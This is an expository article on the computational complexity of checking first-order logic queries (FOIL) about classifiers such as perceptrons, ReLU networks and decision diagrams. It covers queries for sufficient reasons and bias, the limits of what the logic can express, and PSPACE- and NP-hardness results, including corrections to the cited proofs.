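# The computational cost of checking first-order properties of neural networks, perceptrons and decision diagrams

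## The models, their inputs and how the cost of a query is measured

A binary classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns yes or no. Nobody has written down the rule that a machine-learned classifier applies, so an auditor who wants to know how it treats some group of cases has to work that out from the trained model. One way is to write the question as a formula of first-order logic, the logic of "there is" and "for all", and have a computer check whether the formula is true of the model. How much computation this takes depends on the kind of model and the formula.

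A bank's model might decide on loans from seven yes/no features: whether the applicant has a stable job, is over 40, has had previous loans, owns a house, has kids, is married, and has a criminal record. An auditor asks whether the model would ever accept a married applicant without kids. Seven features allow 2⁷ = 128 different applicants, 32 of them married without kids, so the auditor can try all 32. With 60 features there are 2⁶⁰ applicants, about 10¹⁸, and a machine that classifies a billion per second would need 36 years to go through them all. Questions about explanations also involve incomplete applications, in which each feature is 1, 0 or left open. With n features there are 3ⁿ of these, or about 4 × 10²⁸ when n is 60. Listing the model's output for every input is impractical at this size, so a usable method has to work directly from the model's weights or branches.

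The loan example is from *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection* (Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux, 2020), which first posed the question in this form. Researchers had already proposed many separate fairness metrics and explanation scores. The paper suggested a general query language in which users could write their own questions, much as they do with databases. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux wanted answers that follow provably from the model, and a language that treats every model as a black box, so that a query has the same meaning whatever the model's internals. The cost of answering the query still depends on those internals. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) named the logic first-order interpretability logic, or FOIL.

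### Three kinds of model

A model here is a function from n binary features to 0 or 1 that is fixed after training. A number such as age has to be represented by a yes/no feature like "over 40". An *instance* is an input with a value for every feature, and the model accepts an instance when it outputs 1. The running example is a model that accepts an instance if at least three of its five features are 1. It accepts 16 of the 32 instances.

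A *perceptron* has one weight per feature and a threshold t. It outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t. In the running example, all five weights are 1 and the threshold is 3.

A *ReLU network*, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, has layers of hidden units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The final unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Trained classifiers usually end in a smooth sigmoid instead of this hard step. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the step because a trained network's decision depends only on the number that goes into the sigmoid.

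On this definition, a perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer can compute rules that no perceptron can, such as accepting if *exactly* three of the five features are 1. If s is the number of features that are 1, two hidden units computing max(0, s − 3) and max(0, 3 − s) are enough. The final unit gives each of them weight −1 and has bias 0, so it outputs 1 only when both are 0, which happens when s = 3. No perceptron computes this rule, because switching on the fourth feature turns 11000 from a rejection into an acceptance, which requires that feature to have a positive weight, but turns 11100 from an acceptance into a rejection, which requires the same weight to be negative.

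A *binary decision diagram* is a flowchart. Each internal node tests one feature and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1, and every path ends at a leaf marked accept or reject. Paths that have split may merge again. The diagram is *free* (an FBDD) if no path tests the same feature twice. For the running example, a diagram can count the 1s as it goes and stop as soon as the outcome is certain:

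| Node | Feature tested | 1s so far | If the feature is 0 | If the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 1 | 0 | go to B | go to C |
| B | 2 | 0 | go to D | go to E |
| C | 2 | 1 | go to E | go to F |
| D | 3 | 0 | reject | go to G |
| E | 3 | 1 | go to G | go to H |
| F | 3 | 2 | go to H | accept |
| G | 4 | 1 | reject | go to I |
| H | 4 | 2 | go to I | accept |
| I | 5 | 2 | reject | accept |

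The instance 10110 goes from A to C, E and H and then to acceptance, without any test of the fifth feature.

Every path in this diagram tests the features in the same order, which makes it an *ordered* binary decision diagram (OBDD). A *decision tree* is an FBDD whose paths never merge. Unfolding the nine nodes above into a tree gives only 19 nodes, but the gap grows quickly with the number of features. For a majority of 101 features, the counting diagram has 2,601 internal nodes and the unfolded tree has about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves. Arenas and colleagues note that some OBDDs have no decision tree of polynomial size, and some decision trees have no OBDD of polynomial size.

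Complexity results measure the computational resources a query needs against the size of the model. For a diagram, Barceló, Monet and colleagues define size as the number of edges. For a perceptron or a network, it is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the rational weights and biases, so a weight of one million adds about 20. Because large weights add so few bits, the counting trick does not turn every perceptron into a small diagram. For 60 features with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the weights fit in under 2,000 bits, but one node per running total would mean more than 10¹⁸ nodes. A smaller diagram exists for those weights, but Arenas and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time translation into OBDDs or decision trees works for all perceptrons unless P = NP, a condition explained below.

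### Incomplete inputs

A *partial instance* may leave features undefined, written ⊥. Filling in every undefined feature gives a *completion*. The partial instance (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥, 0) has four completions, 11000, 11010, 11100 and 11110, and the running example accepts all but the first. In general, m undefined features give 2ᵐ completions, so a partial instance can compactly represent a very large set of instances. The auditor's "married without kids" is the partial instance (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥), with the bank's features in the order given above.

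A partial instance x is *subsumed* by a partial instance y, written x ⊆ y, if y agrees with x on every feature that x defines. For example, (1, 0, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0, 1), but (1, 0, ⊥) is not subsumed by (1, 1, 1) because they differ on the second feature. The instance y can also have undefined features, as in (1, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0, ⊥). For some pairs, such as (1, ⊥) and (⊥, 1), neither instance is subsumed by the other.

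Partial instances can also express explanations. A *sufficient reason* for the model's answer on an instance is a part of that instance that guarantees the same answer whatever values the other features take. In the running example, (1, 1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) is a sufficient reason for accepting 11101, since all four completions contain at least three 1s. Two defined features are never enough, because the remaining three could all be 0.

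### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. An example is checking whether a given assignment of true and false to the variables of a Boolean formula makes the formula true.

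Deciding whether any such assignment exists is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of a problem in the class NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time; for SAT, the proof is the assignment. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the everyday example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anyone can check a proposed list, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

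The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The typical problem is whether a formula is true under *every* assignment, where a single assignment that makes it false proves that the answer is "no".

Some questions combine the two. One example asks whether, for a given model, instance and number k, there is a sufficient reason that defines at most k features. For 11101 in the running example, the answer is yes when k is 3 and no when k is 2. For a general model, even checking a proposed reason is not obviously easy, because the check ranges over all its completions. The question has the shape "there is a partial instance such that for all completions …", and problems of this shape, with a polynomial-time test at the end, form the class Σ₂ᵖ. Equivalently, Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a subroutine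 for NP problems and each call counts as one step. Adding further alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" gives the higher levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*.

PSPACE puts no limit on the number of quantifier blocks. It contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The typical problem, TQBF, is to decide whether a formula such as ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃ … φ is true when every variable is quantified. Going through all the assignments takes exponential time, but the algorithm can reuse the same memory for each one.

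The last class, #P, contains counting problems. A typical one is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, and the corresponding problem for a model is counting how many completions of a partial instance the model accepts. Seinosuke Toda proved that the whole polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts.

A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any input for A into an input for B with the same answer. For example, deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match reduces to SAT. The formula has three variables per country, one for each colour, and requires that each country has at least one colour and that no two neighbours share one. It is satisfiable exactly when the map has such a colouring, so a fast method for SAT would also give a fast method for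 this problem. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete. A proof that a question about models is NP-hard can therefore start from SAT, or another problem already known to be NP-hard, and encode that problem's inputs as models or queries. A reduction in the opposite direction would only show that the question is no harder than SAT.

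NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. P is contained in NP, and nearly everyone in the field expects the two to differ, but the question was still open as of early December 2026. It is also not known whether every #P function can be computed in polynomial time. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled an algebraic analogue, about circuits that only add and multiply, but Computational Complexity explains that the result does not carry over to ordinary computation.

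NP-hardness also doesn't imply that a problem takes fully exponential time. Theorists used to derive exponential lower bounds from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that SAT needs exponential time even when each clause has at most three literals. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help an auditor with a real model. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. It does help in practice that hardness concerns the worst case. Computational Complexity points out that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers could work well on the problems people care about.

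### Fixed queries and growing queries

An evaluation problem has two inputs that can grow, the model and the query. *Data complexity* measures how the computation needed grows with the model while the query stays fixed, and *combined complexity* lets both grow. The terms come from database theory, where every fixed first-order query has polynomial data complexity. If the query has q quantifiers and the table has N rows, trying every combination takes about N^q steps, which is polynomial in N. This argument fails for classifiers because the table a model represents has 3ⁿ rows, one per partial instance, while the input is only the compact model that generates it.

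Even a short, fixed query can be easy or hard to answer depending on how the model is written. Arenas and colleagues give the example "does the model accept any instance?" If the model is a formula in conjunctive normal form (an AND of ORs), this query is SAT and hence NP-complete. If it is a formula in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs), one pass through the formula answers the query, because any AND that does not require some feature to be both 0 and 1 is satisfied by some instance.

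Arenas and colleagues study data complexity, with a separate problem for each query and each class of models. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux instead tie the length of the query to the size of the model. For a function f, their problem Evaluation-f is:

- **Input:** a model M and a query φ whose length is at most f(|M|), where |M| is the size of M.
- **Output:** yes if φ is true of M, and no otherwise.

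The most important choices of f are constant, linear and polynomial. If f is constant, the maximum query length is fixed whatever the model's size, so the problem's complexity is in effect data complexity. If f is linear or polynomial, the query can grow with the model, and the problem's complexity is combined complexity for queries up to that length.

Auditors have use for more than the constant case. The query for a minimal sufficient reason, one from which no feature can be dropped, has the same length for every model. A query for bias does not. To ask whether two applicants who differ only in protected features, such as marital status, can get different answers, Barceló and colleagues write one condition for each unprotected feature, so the formula grows linearly with the number of features. (A partial instance that a query mentions by name has to count as a single symbol here. Otherwise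 even "married without kids" would get longer with every feature the bank added.)

A polynomial bound for constant-length queries can be a weak guarantee, because the exponent may depend on the query. For example, an algorithm that takes |M|^|φ| steps is polynomial for each fixed query length, but on a model of size 1,000 it takes 10⁹ steps for a query of length 3 and 10⁶⁰ for one of length 20. If the query can grow linearly with the model, the algorithm is no longer polynomial.

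When a result covers a family of bounds, such as "linear", the convention is that an upper bound must hold for every function f in the family, while a lower bound needs to hold for only one. A proof that linear-length queries are hard therefore leaves open whether constant-length queries are hard.

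## Writing audit questions in first-order logic

A FOIL query is a formula about partial instances. Its basic statements are Pos(x), x ⊆ y and x = y, where x = y is shorthand for "x ⊆ y and y ⊆ x". An auditor combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if) and the quantifiers ∃x (there is an x) and ∀x (for all x).

The variables range over all 3ⁿ partial instances, or 2,187 for the bank's seven features. Pos(x) is true if x is a full instance that the model accepts. If any feature of x is undefined, Pos(x) is false, even when the model accepts every completion of x.

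FOIL has no symbol for "married" or any other feature. A query refers to features through partial instances that the auditor supplies, so "x is married" becomes (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x. The question whether the bank's model would ever accept a married applicant without kids translates in three steps:

- "Would it ever" asks for the existence of an applicant, which gives ∃x.
- "Accept" gives Pos(x). This also forces x to be a complete application.
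- "Married without kids" gives (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x.

The whole query is

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x).

In Barceló and colleagues' sample session, the answer is yes. The same query for unmarried applicants with kids, which uses the partial instance (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 1, 0, ⊥) instead, gets the answer no. The bank's model therefore rejects every unmarried parent, whatever their job, age or record. Arenas and colleagues write both queries as one formula, ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x), and the auditor chooses the group by setting the free variable u.

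### Full and partial instances

It is easy to forget that Pos is false of partial instances. "The model accepts every input" looks like ∀x Pos(x), but that formula is false for every model, because x can be the partial instance with all features undefined. Barceló and colleagues make this slip in one of their hardness proofs. Likewise, ∃x ¬Pos(x) is true for every model and so can't express "the model rejects some input". Both questions need a formula that picks out the full instances:

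Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y).

Full(x) holds when x has no missing values. "Every input is accepted" is then ∀x (Full(x) → Pos(x)), and "some input is rejected" is ∃x (Full(x) ∧ ¬Pos(x)). "Every input is rejected" is ∀x ¬Pos(x), which doesn't need Full(x) because partial instances always satisfy ¬Pos(x).

Arenas and colleagues prove that no formula using only "there is" can define fullness, so the "for all" inside Full is unavoidable. Suppose such a formula existed. In a model that has one feature and rejects everything, it would be true of the instance (0), which is full. If we add a second feature, keep the model rejecting everything, and leave the new feature undefined, (0) becomes (0, ⊥). The ⊆ relations among the old partial instances stay the same, and Pos is still false everywhere. Whatever examples made the formula true of (0) also make it true of (0, ⊥), which is not full.

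### Formulas for explanations

With Full in hand, an auditor can ask about all completions of a partial instance at once:

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y))

AllNeg(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → ¬Pos(y)).

AllPos of "married without kids" would mean that the bank accepts everyone in that group. The formula for "y is a sufficient reason for the model's answer on x" is similar:

SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z ((y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))).

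The last part covers acceptances and rejections together, because it only requires the answers on x and z to agree. In the running example, SR holds for x = 11101 and y = (1, 1, 1, ⊥, ⊥). It also holds for y = 11101, since every instance is trivially a sufficient reason for itself. To exclude reasons with superfluous features, Arenas and colleagues add a condition:

MSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z ((z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x, z)) → z = y).

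This formula holds when y is a *minimal* sufficient reason. The earlier formula by Barceló and colleagues has y ⊆ z instead of z ⊆ y, although their definition in words is correct. Their formula therefore requires that no sufficient reason properly *extends* y. Because x itself is always a sufficient reason that extends y, only y = x satisfies their formula. For 11101, (1, 1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) would fail and only the whole instance would pass.

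Further questions build on these formulas. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, distinguish features that are *necessary* for a decision, because every sufficient reason contains them, from features that are *relevant*, because at least one minimal sufficient reason does. If y keeps just one feature of a full instance x, these are

Necessary(x, y) = ∀z (SR(x, z) → y ⊆ z)

Relevant(x, y) = ∃z (MSR(x, z) ∧ y ⊆ z).

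For 11101 in the running example, any three of the four 1s form a minimal sufficient reason, so each 1 is relevant but not necessary, and the 0 is neither relevant nor necessary. For 11100, all three 1s are necessary. A rejected applicant could use the same formulas to ask whether their criminal record was necessary for the rejection or only part of one possible justification for it.

### Formulas for bias

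The bias query starts from a set of *protected* features that should not influence decisions. A decision on an input x is biased if some input y differs from x only in protected features and gets the opposite decision. A model is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Barceló and colleagues give an example in which marital status and criminal record are protected. Two applicants have a stable job, are over 40, have had previous loans, are married, and have neither a house nor kids. The model accepts the one without a criminal record and rejects the other, so it is biased.

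To write this in FOIL, the auditor has to express that x and y agree on every unprotected feature. Barceló and colleagues use one condition per feature, but Arenas and colleagues found a formula of fixed length:

Match(x, y, u, v) = ∀z ((z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y)).

For u the auditor supplies the partial instance with 0 in every unprotected feature and ⊥ elsewhere, and for v the same with 1 instead of 0. In the bank example these are (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ⊥, ⊥) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ⊥, ⊥). Among the values of z below u is (0, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥), and for this z the condition is that x lacks a stable job exactly when y does. Other choices of z test the other features in the same way. The list of features has moved out of the formula and into its parameters. The two bias formulas are then

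BiasedDecision(x, u, v) = Full(x) ∧ ∃y (Full(y) ∧ Match(x, y, u, v) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y)))

BiasedModel(u, v) = ∃x BiasedDecision(x, u, v).

Full(y) is essential here because without it, y could be a copy of x with the marital status left undefined. Pos is false for that copy, so every acceptance would count as biased.

This notion of bias is narrow because it detects only the direct influence of protected features. Both papers present it only as an example, and Barceló and colleagues call it "(very) restricted and simplistic". Suppose marital status is protected and a model accepts exactly the applicants who own a house. BiasedModel is false, because changing someone's marital status never changes the answer. But if 80% of married applicants own a house and 40% of unmarried ones do, the model accepts married applicants at twice the rate. So when protected features are correlated with the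 others, a model can be unbiased in this sense and still violate demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across protected groups. This contradicts a remark by Barceló and colleagues that a model which is unbiased in their sense also satisfies demographic parity.

The notion can also be too strict. One pair of applicants is enough for a model to count as biased, even if no such applicants exist. The variables range over every combination of feature values, so if a model had features for "under 25" and "over 40", both applicants in the pair could be under 25 and over 40 at once. FOIL contains no information about which inputs are common, rare or impossible.

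### What FOIL cannot express

A minimal sufficient reason is not always the smallest one. For example, suppose a model with five features accepts if the first two are both 1 or the last three are all 1. The instance 11111 then has two minimal sufficient reasons, (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) and (⊥, ⊥, 1, 1, 1). MSR holds for both, but someone who wants the shortest explanation would prefer the first.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, state that there is no FOIL formula φ(x, y) that holds, for every decision tree, exactly when y is a sufficient reason for x with the fewest possible defined features. *EXPLAINER* restates the theorem and calls the smallest sufficient reason a "minimum abductive explanation".

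The proof uses the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, a standard tool for showing that a logic cannot express something. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play on two models. In each round, Spoiler picks a partial instance of either model, and Duplicator answers with a partial instance of the other. Duplicator wins if, after k rounds, the instances picked from one model satisfy the same equalities, ⊆ relations and Pos predicates as the corresponding instances from the other. If Duplicator can always win, then every formula whose quantifiers nest at most k deep has the same truth value in both models.

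Suppose that a formula with nesting depth k did define the smallest sufficient reason, and let N = 3ᵏ. Tree A has two blocks of N features each, and accepts if at least one block is all 1. Tree B works the same way, but its second block has N + 1 features. These are small trees, with roughly N² nodes. On each side, x is the instance with 1 everywhere, and y keeps only the second block:

| | Features in first block | Features in second block | Is y a smallest sufficient reason? |
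|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | N | N | yes, tied with the first block |
| Tree B | N | N + 1 | no, the first block is smaller |

The formula would have to be true for tree A and false for tree B. But Duplicator can still win the k-round game with x and y already chosen as the first picks.

In the first block, which has the same length in both trees, Duplicator copies whatever Spoiler does. In the second block an exact copy is impossible, but sizes only have to match roughly. The features there fall into groups according to the values they have had in the picks so far, and each new pick splits a group into at most three parts, for 0, 1 and ⊥. With j rounds left to play, Duplicator makes sure that corresponding groups in the two trees either have the same size or both contain at least 3ʲ features. When a group with at least 3ʲ⁺¹ features splits in three, one part must have 3ʲ or more, and that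 part can absorb any difference in size. At the start the second block is a single group, with 3ᵏ features in one tree and 3ᵏ + 1 in the other, so the condition holds. At the end, corresponding groups are either both empty or both non-empty, and this is enough to make ⊆, equality and Pos agree. (The main text of *EXPLAINER* gives the blocks about 2ᵏ features, but the lemma it relies on needs 3ᵏ.)

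Although the theorem rules out any single formula that works for trees of every size, FOIL can still compare the size of a reason with a fixed number. For example, y defines at most three features if there is no chain z₀ ⊂ z₁ ⊂ z₂ ⊂ z₃ ⊂ y, where ⊂ means "⊆ but not equal". An auditor can therefore ask for a sufficient reason with at most three features, but a larger limit needs a longer chain.

Some questions about the smallest set of features also fall outside the theorem. Arenas and colleagues consider sets of features that determine the model's answer on *every* instance. The smallest such set contains exactly the features that affect some decision. Every other determining set must include all of them, so the minimal set is unique and a FOIL formula for minimality defines it. Minimal sufficient reasons need not be unique, as the two blocks show.

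### Extensions

The most direct repair is a new predicate that compares numbers of features. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues write x ≼ y if y has at least as many defined features as x, and x ≺ y if it has strictly more. The smallest sufficient reason then takes one line:

MinimumSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬SR(x, z)).

The new predicate ≼ does not make ⊆ redundant. The partial instances (⊥, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ⊥) have the same number of defined features, so ≼ does not distinguish them, but ⊆ does, since (⊥, ⊥, 0) is subsumed by only the first. The paper builds its query language, ExplAIner, from both predicates and restricts quantifier alternation to reduce the computation needed to evaluate queries.

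An auditor can also use ≼ to ask how to reverse the decision on an application by changing the fewest features. Any two full instances determine a partial instance that keeps the features on which they agree and leaves the rest undefined. The more features it defines, the closer the two instances are, so ≼ can compare distances by comparing these partial instances. An instance y is a nearest alternative to x if it gets the opposite answer and no other instance with the opposite answer is closer to x. Barceló and colleagues had earlier proposed expressing such questions with a function that marks the differences between two instances, together with predicates for "contains at most k ones".

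Both early papers suggest adding counting to the language. A term such as #y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y)) would return the number of completions of x that the model accepts, which is 3 for (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥, 0) in the running example. An auditor could then ask whether the bank's model accepts more of the possible applicants with kids than of those without. Counting alone isn't enough to express SHAP scores, which are widely used to measure how much each feature contributed to a decision. Arenas and colleagues note that a SHAP score is a weighted sum with a count for every subset of the features, so the language would also need a way to go through the subsets.

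Finally, a separate predicate for each model, Pos₁ and Pos₂, would let an auditor compare a new model with the one it replaces. "Does the new model reject a married applicant whom the old one accepted?" becomes

∃x (Pos₁(x) ∧ ¬Pos₂(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x).

Here Pos₁(x) implies that x is a full instance, so Full(x) is unnecessary. It is also unnecessary in ∀x (Pos₁(x) ↔ Pos₂(x)), the query for whether the two models agree on every input, because both predicates are false of every partial instance.

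## Long queries are hard for every kind of model

If the length of a query can grow with the size of the model, evaluating it takes only polynomial memory but, as far as anyone knows, exponential time. This holds for small decision trees as well as ReLU networks.

### Polynomial memory is enough

A computer can evaluate any FOIL query by brute force in very little memory. For a query ∃x ψ, it sets x to each of the 3ⁿ partial instances in turn and evaluates ψ, reusing the same memory each time and recording the result as one bit. The query is true if ψ holds for at least one partial instance, and ∀x ψ is true if ψ holds for all of them. The computer handles any quantifiers inside ψ with nested loops of the same kind. Once every variable has a value, only basic statements remain. Checking x ⊆ y or x = y takes one pass over the features, and checking Pos(x) takes one run of the model if x is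 full.

At any moment, the computer stores one partial instance per quantifier, plus whatever memory it needs to run the model. With two bits per feature, 100 quantifiers over 60 features take 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. But checking every combination of values would take far too long, because there are 3⁶⁰⁰⁰ of them, more than 10²⁸⁶².

If the query's length is polynomial in the size of the model, then so is the memory, and the problem is in PSPACE. Barceló and colleagues prove this for every model whose output a computer can work out in polynomial memory. Decision diagrams, perceptrons and ReLU networks all meet this condition easily, since running them takes only polynomial time. (Membership in PSPACE also means that a company with a lot of computing power could convince an auditor of an answer through an interactive proof.)

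### Encoding quantified Boolean formulas

A reduction from TQBF, the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, proves the matching lower bound. A polynomial-time method for linear-length FOIL queries would therefore imply P = PSPACE, and hence P = NP.

The reduction starts from a formula Q₁p₁ Q₂p₂ … Qₘpₘ φ, where each Q is ∃ or ∀, each p is a variable that can be true or false, and φ has no quantifiers. It produces a model and a query:

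1. The model outputs the value of its first feature and ignores the rest.
2. In φ, Pos(xᵢ) replaces every occurrence of pᵢ.
3. In front of φ, Qᵢxᵢ replaces Qᵢpᵢ.

Each xᵢ here is a variable for a whole input, not the i-th feature of one input.

The new query has the same truth value as the original formula. When all variables except the innermost, xₘ, have fixed values, the formula inside the innermost quantifier depends on xₘ only through Pos(xₘ), which is true for some partial instances and false for others. Many values of xₘ give the same truth value, but repetition doesn't affect "there is" or "for all". So ∃xₘ holds exactly when ∃pₘ does, and ∀xₘ exactly when ∀pₘ does. The same argument applies to each remaining quantifier, from the inside out.

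For example, take the formula

∀p ∃q ((p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)).

The part in brackets means that exactly one of p and q is true. The formula is true because q can always be the opposite of p. The reduction turns it into

∀x ∃y ((Pos(x) ∨ Pos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) ∨ ¬Pos(y))).

The example needs only two features, which give nine partial instances. Pos is true only of 10 and 11. If x is 10 or 11, y = 00 makes the bracket true. For the other seven values of x, y = 10 makes it true. The query is therefore true, as is the formula.

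Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃q ∀p, which is false because no single q is the opposite of both values of p. The query ∃y ∀x is also false, because x = 10 makes the bracket false when Pos(y) is true, and x = 00 makes it false when Pos(y) is false.

If query length is bounded linearly in the size of the model, a long query requires a large model. Barceló and colleagues give the model one feature per variable, which is enough when the formula's length is proportional to its number of variables. To cover longer formulas, we can give the model one feature for every symbol in the formula. A perceptron then grows with the formula because it has a weight for every feature, even if most of the weights are 0. A decision tree that tests only the first feature has two edges however many features there are, so we need to add redundant nodes. The edge for 0 can lead straight to a reject leaf, and the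 edge for 1 to a chain of nodes that test the remaining features but always lead to acceptance. With N features, this tree has 2N edges.

### The kind of model makes no difference

Every class of models in this comparison contains a model that outputs the first feature of its input. As a perceptron, this model has weights 1, 0, …, 0 and threshold 1. As a ReLU network with a hidden layer, it has one hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁) and an output unit with weight 1 and bias −1. Barceló and colleagues state the hardness result for FBDDs and perceptrons, but the same reduction works for decision trees and ReLU networks. Together with the upper bound, this makes evaluating queries of linear or polynomial length PSPACE-complete for all of these classes.

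The reduction works for any model that accepts at least one instance, including the bank's. It only requires Pos to be true of some inputs and false of others, and Pos is always false of the partial instance with every feature undefined. We can also remove the model from the formula by replacing each pᵢ with xᵢ ⊆ (⊥, …, ⊥), which is true exactly when xᵢ has no defined features. The reduction then works even for a model that rejects everything.

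Evaluating queries of unbounded length is PSPACE-hard even for a model with one feature. Such a model has only three partial instances, 0, 1 and ⊥, and an auditor could write down its complete behaviour in two rows. The reduction uses extra features only to keep the query within a linear bound.

PSPACE-hardness here therefore reflects the expressive power of the queries rather than the opacity of neural networks, since the problem is also PSPACE-hard for a tree that anyone can read at a glance. Barceló and colleagues conclude that queries are easier to evaluate over trees and perceptrons than over networks, but their evidence for this comes from constant-length queries.

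Not every long query is this hard. The bias query also grows linearly, but it is in NP for all these models because a pair of applicants who reveal the bias is a short proof of it. Queries from the TQBF reduction can alternate between "there is" and "for all" as many times as the original formula, and few audit questions alternate that much.

### Hardness with a single quantifier

Queries can be hard even without quantifier alternation. Barceló and colleagues also show that linear-length queries with just one quantifier are NP-hard, whatever the model. These queries use only ⊆, not Pos. The proof has a gap, but adding one condition closes it.

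The reduction starts from SAT for formulas in conjunctive normal form. First, it splits every clause that mixes negated and unnegated variables. For example, p ∨ ¬q becomes two clauses with a new variable s:

(s ∨ p) ∧ (¬s ∨ ¬q).

If s is false, the first of these requires p to be true, and if s is true, the second requires q to be false. So some value of s satisfies both exactly when the original clause is true. After this step, each clause contains only unnegated variables or only negated ones.

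The query then looks for a partial instance x that represents a satisfying assignment. There is one feature per variable, with 1 for true and ⊥ for false. Each clause becomes a condition on x:

- For a clause of unnegated variables, let b have ⊥ at those variables and 1 everywhere else. The condition is ¬(x ⊆ b). If x contains only 1 and ⊥, then x ⊆ b would mean that all the variables in the clause are false, so the condition requires at least one of them to be true.
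- For a clause of negated variables, let b have 1 at those variables and ⊥ everywhere else. The condition is ¬(b ⊆ x). Here b ⊆ x would mean that all the variables are true, so the condition requires at least one of them to be false.

The query is ∃x followed by all of these conditions, joined by "and". Its length is proportional to the number of clauses if each b counts as one symbol. SAT remains NP-hard when the number of clauses is at most proportional to the number of variables, so checking these queries is NP-hard even when their length is at most linear in the number of variables.

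The printed proof assumes that x contains only 1 and ⊥ "by construction". That is true of each b, but x is a quantified variable and can also contain 0. The formula (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ q ∧ ¬p shows what goes wrong. It has no satisfying assignment, since q has to be true and p false, which makes the first clause false. With the features in the order p, q, s, the reduction gives four conditions:

| Clause | Condition on x |
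|---|---|
| s ∨ p | ¬(x ⊆ (⊥, 1, ⊥)) |
| ¬s ∨ ¬q | ¬((⊥, 1, 1) ⊆ x) |
| q | ¬(x ⊆ (1, ⊥, 1)) |
| ¬p | ¬((1, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x) |

The instance x = (0, 0, 0) meets all four. No b subsumes it, because no b contains a 0, and it subsumes no b, because each b contains a 1 where x has a 0. The query is therefore true even though the formula is unsatisfiable. The printed query is likewise true for every other formula, so the reduction fails.

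Adding the condition x ⊆ (1, …, 1) repairs the query by excluding every x that contains a 0. In the example, x must then have 1 for q and ⊥ for p. The condition for s ∨ p forces s to be 1, but this violates the condition for ¬s ∨ ¬q, so the repaired query is false. Without the clause ¬p, the formula is satisfiable and x = (1, 1, ⊥) meets all the remaining conditions. In general, every satisfying assignment gives an x that contains only 1s and ⊥s, so the new condition never excludes a genuine solution. The query still has one quantifier and linear length.

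Such a query is also in NP for any model that runs in polynomial time, since a suitable x is a short proof that the answer is yes. Negating the query turns ∃x into ∀x, and the negated query is co-NP-hard.

### Fixed queries about subsumption are easy

The one-quantifier reduction needs a new partial instance b for every clause. A fixed query can contain only a fixed number of these instances, so the difficulty disappears. Arenas and colleagues prove in *EXPLAINER* that evaluating any fixed formula over ⊆ takes polynomial time, however many quantifiers it has and however often they alternate. The result also covers ≼, the predicate that compares numbers of defined features.

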